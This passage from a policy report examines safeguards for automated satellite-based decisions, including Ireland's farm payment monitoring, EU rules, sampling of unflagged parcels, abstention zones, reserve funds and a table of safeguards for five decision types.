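People who don't reply need as much attention as those who do. In 2025, 85% of the Irish farmers who received a notification answered it, either themselves or through an adviser (Agriland's *How much did DAFM pay out in farm schemes in 2025?*). The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine said in 2023 that not replying carried no penalty, but it withheld payment on red parcels until somebody resolved the issue (Agriland's *DAFM*). Its notice for 2026, *Update for participants in the Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme (ACRES)*, warns that failing to respond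 may delay payment, and a long delay can feel much like a penalty to a farmer with bills to pay.

The EU rule is stricter for conditions that only a photograph can prove. If the farmer sends nothing, the authority must treat the condition as unmet. The Commission originally wanted countries to bring at least 70% of the schemes with such conditions into the system before 2027. It made this optional in September 2024, but the version of the European Commission's *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2022/1173 der Kommission* (2022) in force since January 2026 still includes the rule on missing responses. An authority that uses this rule should at least telephone farmers who haven't answered, since some may be ill or unable to use the app.

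Ireland generally gives farmers the benefit of the doubt. Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026) reports that the department may pay for yellow parcels as well as green ones, and that only a red flag may lead to a notification. This is close to letting software approve claims but not refuse them, and it means accepting some wrong payments.

In one case described in the Irish parliament, the department notified a farmer on 14 September 2023 and received a photograph a week later (Oireachtas, 2023). The photograph didn't settle the matter, so an inspector visited on 6 October, but on 24 October the farmer was still waiting for the result. A deadline for the visit alone would not have helped, because the farmer needed a decision. The department planned to use the inspector's findings to update its map of the parcel, which should prevent the same mistake the next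 year.

The Irish system costs €1.13 million a year to run, or about €1 per parcel. That figure covers the monitoring service but probably not the time farmers spend walking to fields to photograph them.

### Checking places without a flag

Appeals and photographs mostly reveal wrong flags. To find missed cases, inspectors have to visit randomly chosen places where the software found nothing.

If inspectors visit 400 unflagged parcels and find four that should have been flagged, that 1% rate suggests 10,000 missed cases in a country with a million unflagged parcels. With so few cases in the sample, the true number could be from about 3,000 to 25,000. Even if inspectors visited 300 unflagged parcels and found no errors, up to 1% of all unflagged parcels could still be missed cases.

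Most of these visits go to people who have done nothing wrong, so managers are often tempted to cut them. Inspectors can also spoil the sample by skipping remote farms or announcing their visits so early that an owner can hide the evidence.

EU countries must test the Area Monitoring System (AMS) on a sample of parcels each year and propose remedies for any deficiencies. The amended EU rules exclude from the test schemes whose conditions the system can't monitor at all. The European Commission expected the narrower test to reduce farm visits, and it left the other conditions to each country's ordinary controls. However, a good test result gives no information about the conditions outside the test.

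An agency should publish the results separately for each region and type of land. Software that is right on 98% of 900 arable fields and 68% of 100 hill pastures is right on 95% overall, and a hill farmer who sees only the average will trust it too much. But checking 100 parcels of each of five land types in ten regions takes 5,000 visits, which is expensive, so a small country might have to combine several years of results.

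### Places where the software should abstain

Where the error rate is too high for a decision, the agency can declare a zone in which the software's output may not trigger any action. If a rule relied on the peat map, England's lowland peat would be a sensible candidate for such a zone, because the mapmakers had few survey points there. Soybean fields under monsoon cloud in Madhya Pradesh would be another. The AMS has a similar limit, since it covers only payment conditions that satellite images or equivalent data can show.

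An abstention zone moves work back to people, and it can fail badly if nobody does that work. Illegal loggers could move into a forest zone where they know alerts have no effect. After a hurricane, a neighbourhood under cloud might get no help because the map has no data for it. Each zone therefore needs a substitute, such as patrols, drones or a phone call to a local official, and a date for the agency to review whether the zone is still necessary.

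Software can also leave individual decisions to a person. In Lim's design for disaster warnings, a recommendation goes to a municipal operator when the system's confidence falls below a set level, along with the data sources, the model version and an estimate of the uncertainty. Lim adds a limit on how many people one automated message can reach and a period in which staff can withdraw it. A mistaken evacuation order might then disturb one district instead of a whole city. The limit would also slow a correct warning, so it suits a slow river flood better than a flash flood.

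### Records that the person affected can see

For every decision, an agency should save the satellite image and its date, the versions of the model and the property map, and the threshold it applied. Storing these records costs little compared with a dispute in which nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made.

The record fails as a safeguard if only the agency can open it. EuroGeographics argued that farmers should at least be able to see the images that led to a flag. This is easy with Sentinel images, which are free, but sharper commercial images may come with restrictions on sharing. An agency that buys them could negotiate the right to show each image to the person it affects.

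### Reserve funds for losses an index misses

An appeal can't help a farmer whose loss the insurance index was not designed to measure, such as pest damage under a rainfall policy, because there is no error to correct. A reserve fund can cover some of these losses.

Suppose 10,000 farmers each insure a crop for $100. In nine years out of ten, the index misses a total loss on 100 farms. In the tenth, a pest destroys the crop on 2,000 farms and the index misses those losses too. The average is 290 farms a year, so the fund needs $2.90 a year from each farmer, plus running costs. But if the pest comes in the first year, the fund holds $29,000 against losses of $200,000 and can pay only about 15 cents for each dollar lost. It therefore needs starting capital or a government guarantee.

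Somebody also has to verify the losses, which brings back the inspections that the index was supposed to avoid and the opportunity for favouritism that farmers in Madhya Pradesh complained about. Sampling can limit both problems. When enough farmers in an area report a loss, outside surveyors could harvest a few randomly chosen plots, and the fund could pay everyone in the area according to the result. A farmer whose field was the only one ruined would still get nothing, because one report would not trigger the sampling.

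### Five decisions compared

This table lists decisions that an agency might base partly on satellite data. For each one, it gives the highest degree of automation that seems defensible and the minimum safeguards the agency should have in place first. Wherever the table requires a person, that person needs the authority, time and independent evidence to change the result. The law may require more than these minimum safeguards.

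| Decision | Degree of automation | Minimum safeguards | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search priority | Advice, with a very low threshold for action | Mark unseen areas as unknown; let ground reports override the map; save each version | A missed survivor costs far more than a wasted trip, and a coordinator can redirect a team quickly |
| Emergency cash | Automatic approval, with a person making every refusal | Take applications from outside the mapped area; set a deadline for refusals; hold back money for late claims; check a random sample after payment | Families need money within days, and maps miss many of the people in need |
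| Crop compensation | Automatic payment, with an appeal against factual errors | Publish the index and its inputs; harvest random plots; run a reserve fund | Speed and fixed rules are the main benefits, but an index can't detect every loss |
| Land embargo | Flag for review; default decision with appeal if clearing is still under way | Search for permits; notify the registered holder before the order, or on the same day if it is urgent; set a deadline for appeals, with a site visit if the documents don't settle the case | A wrongful order can cost a farmer a season's income, while a long delay lets an offender profit |
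| Land zoning | Advice | Visit in the right season; ask the people who use the land; declare abstention zones; allow exceptions for single sites | There is rarely any urgency, the effects last for decades, and images don't show rights or seasonal use |
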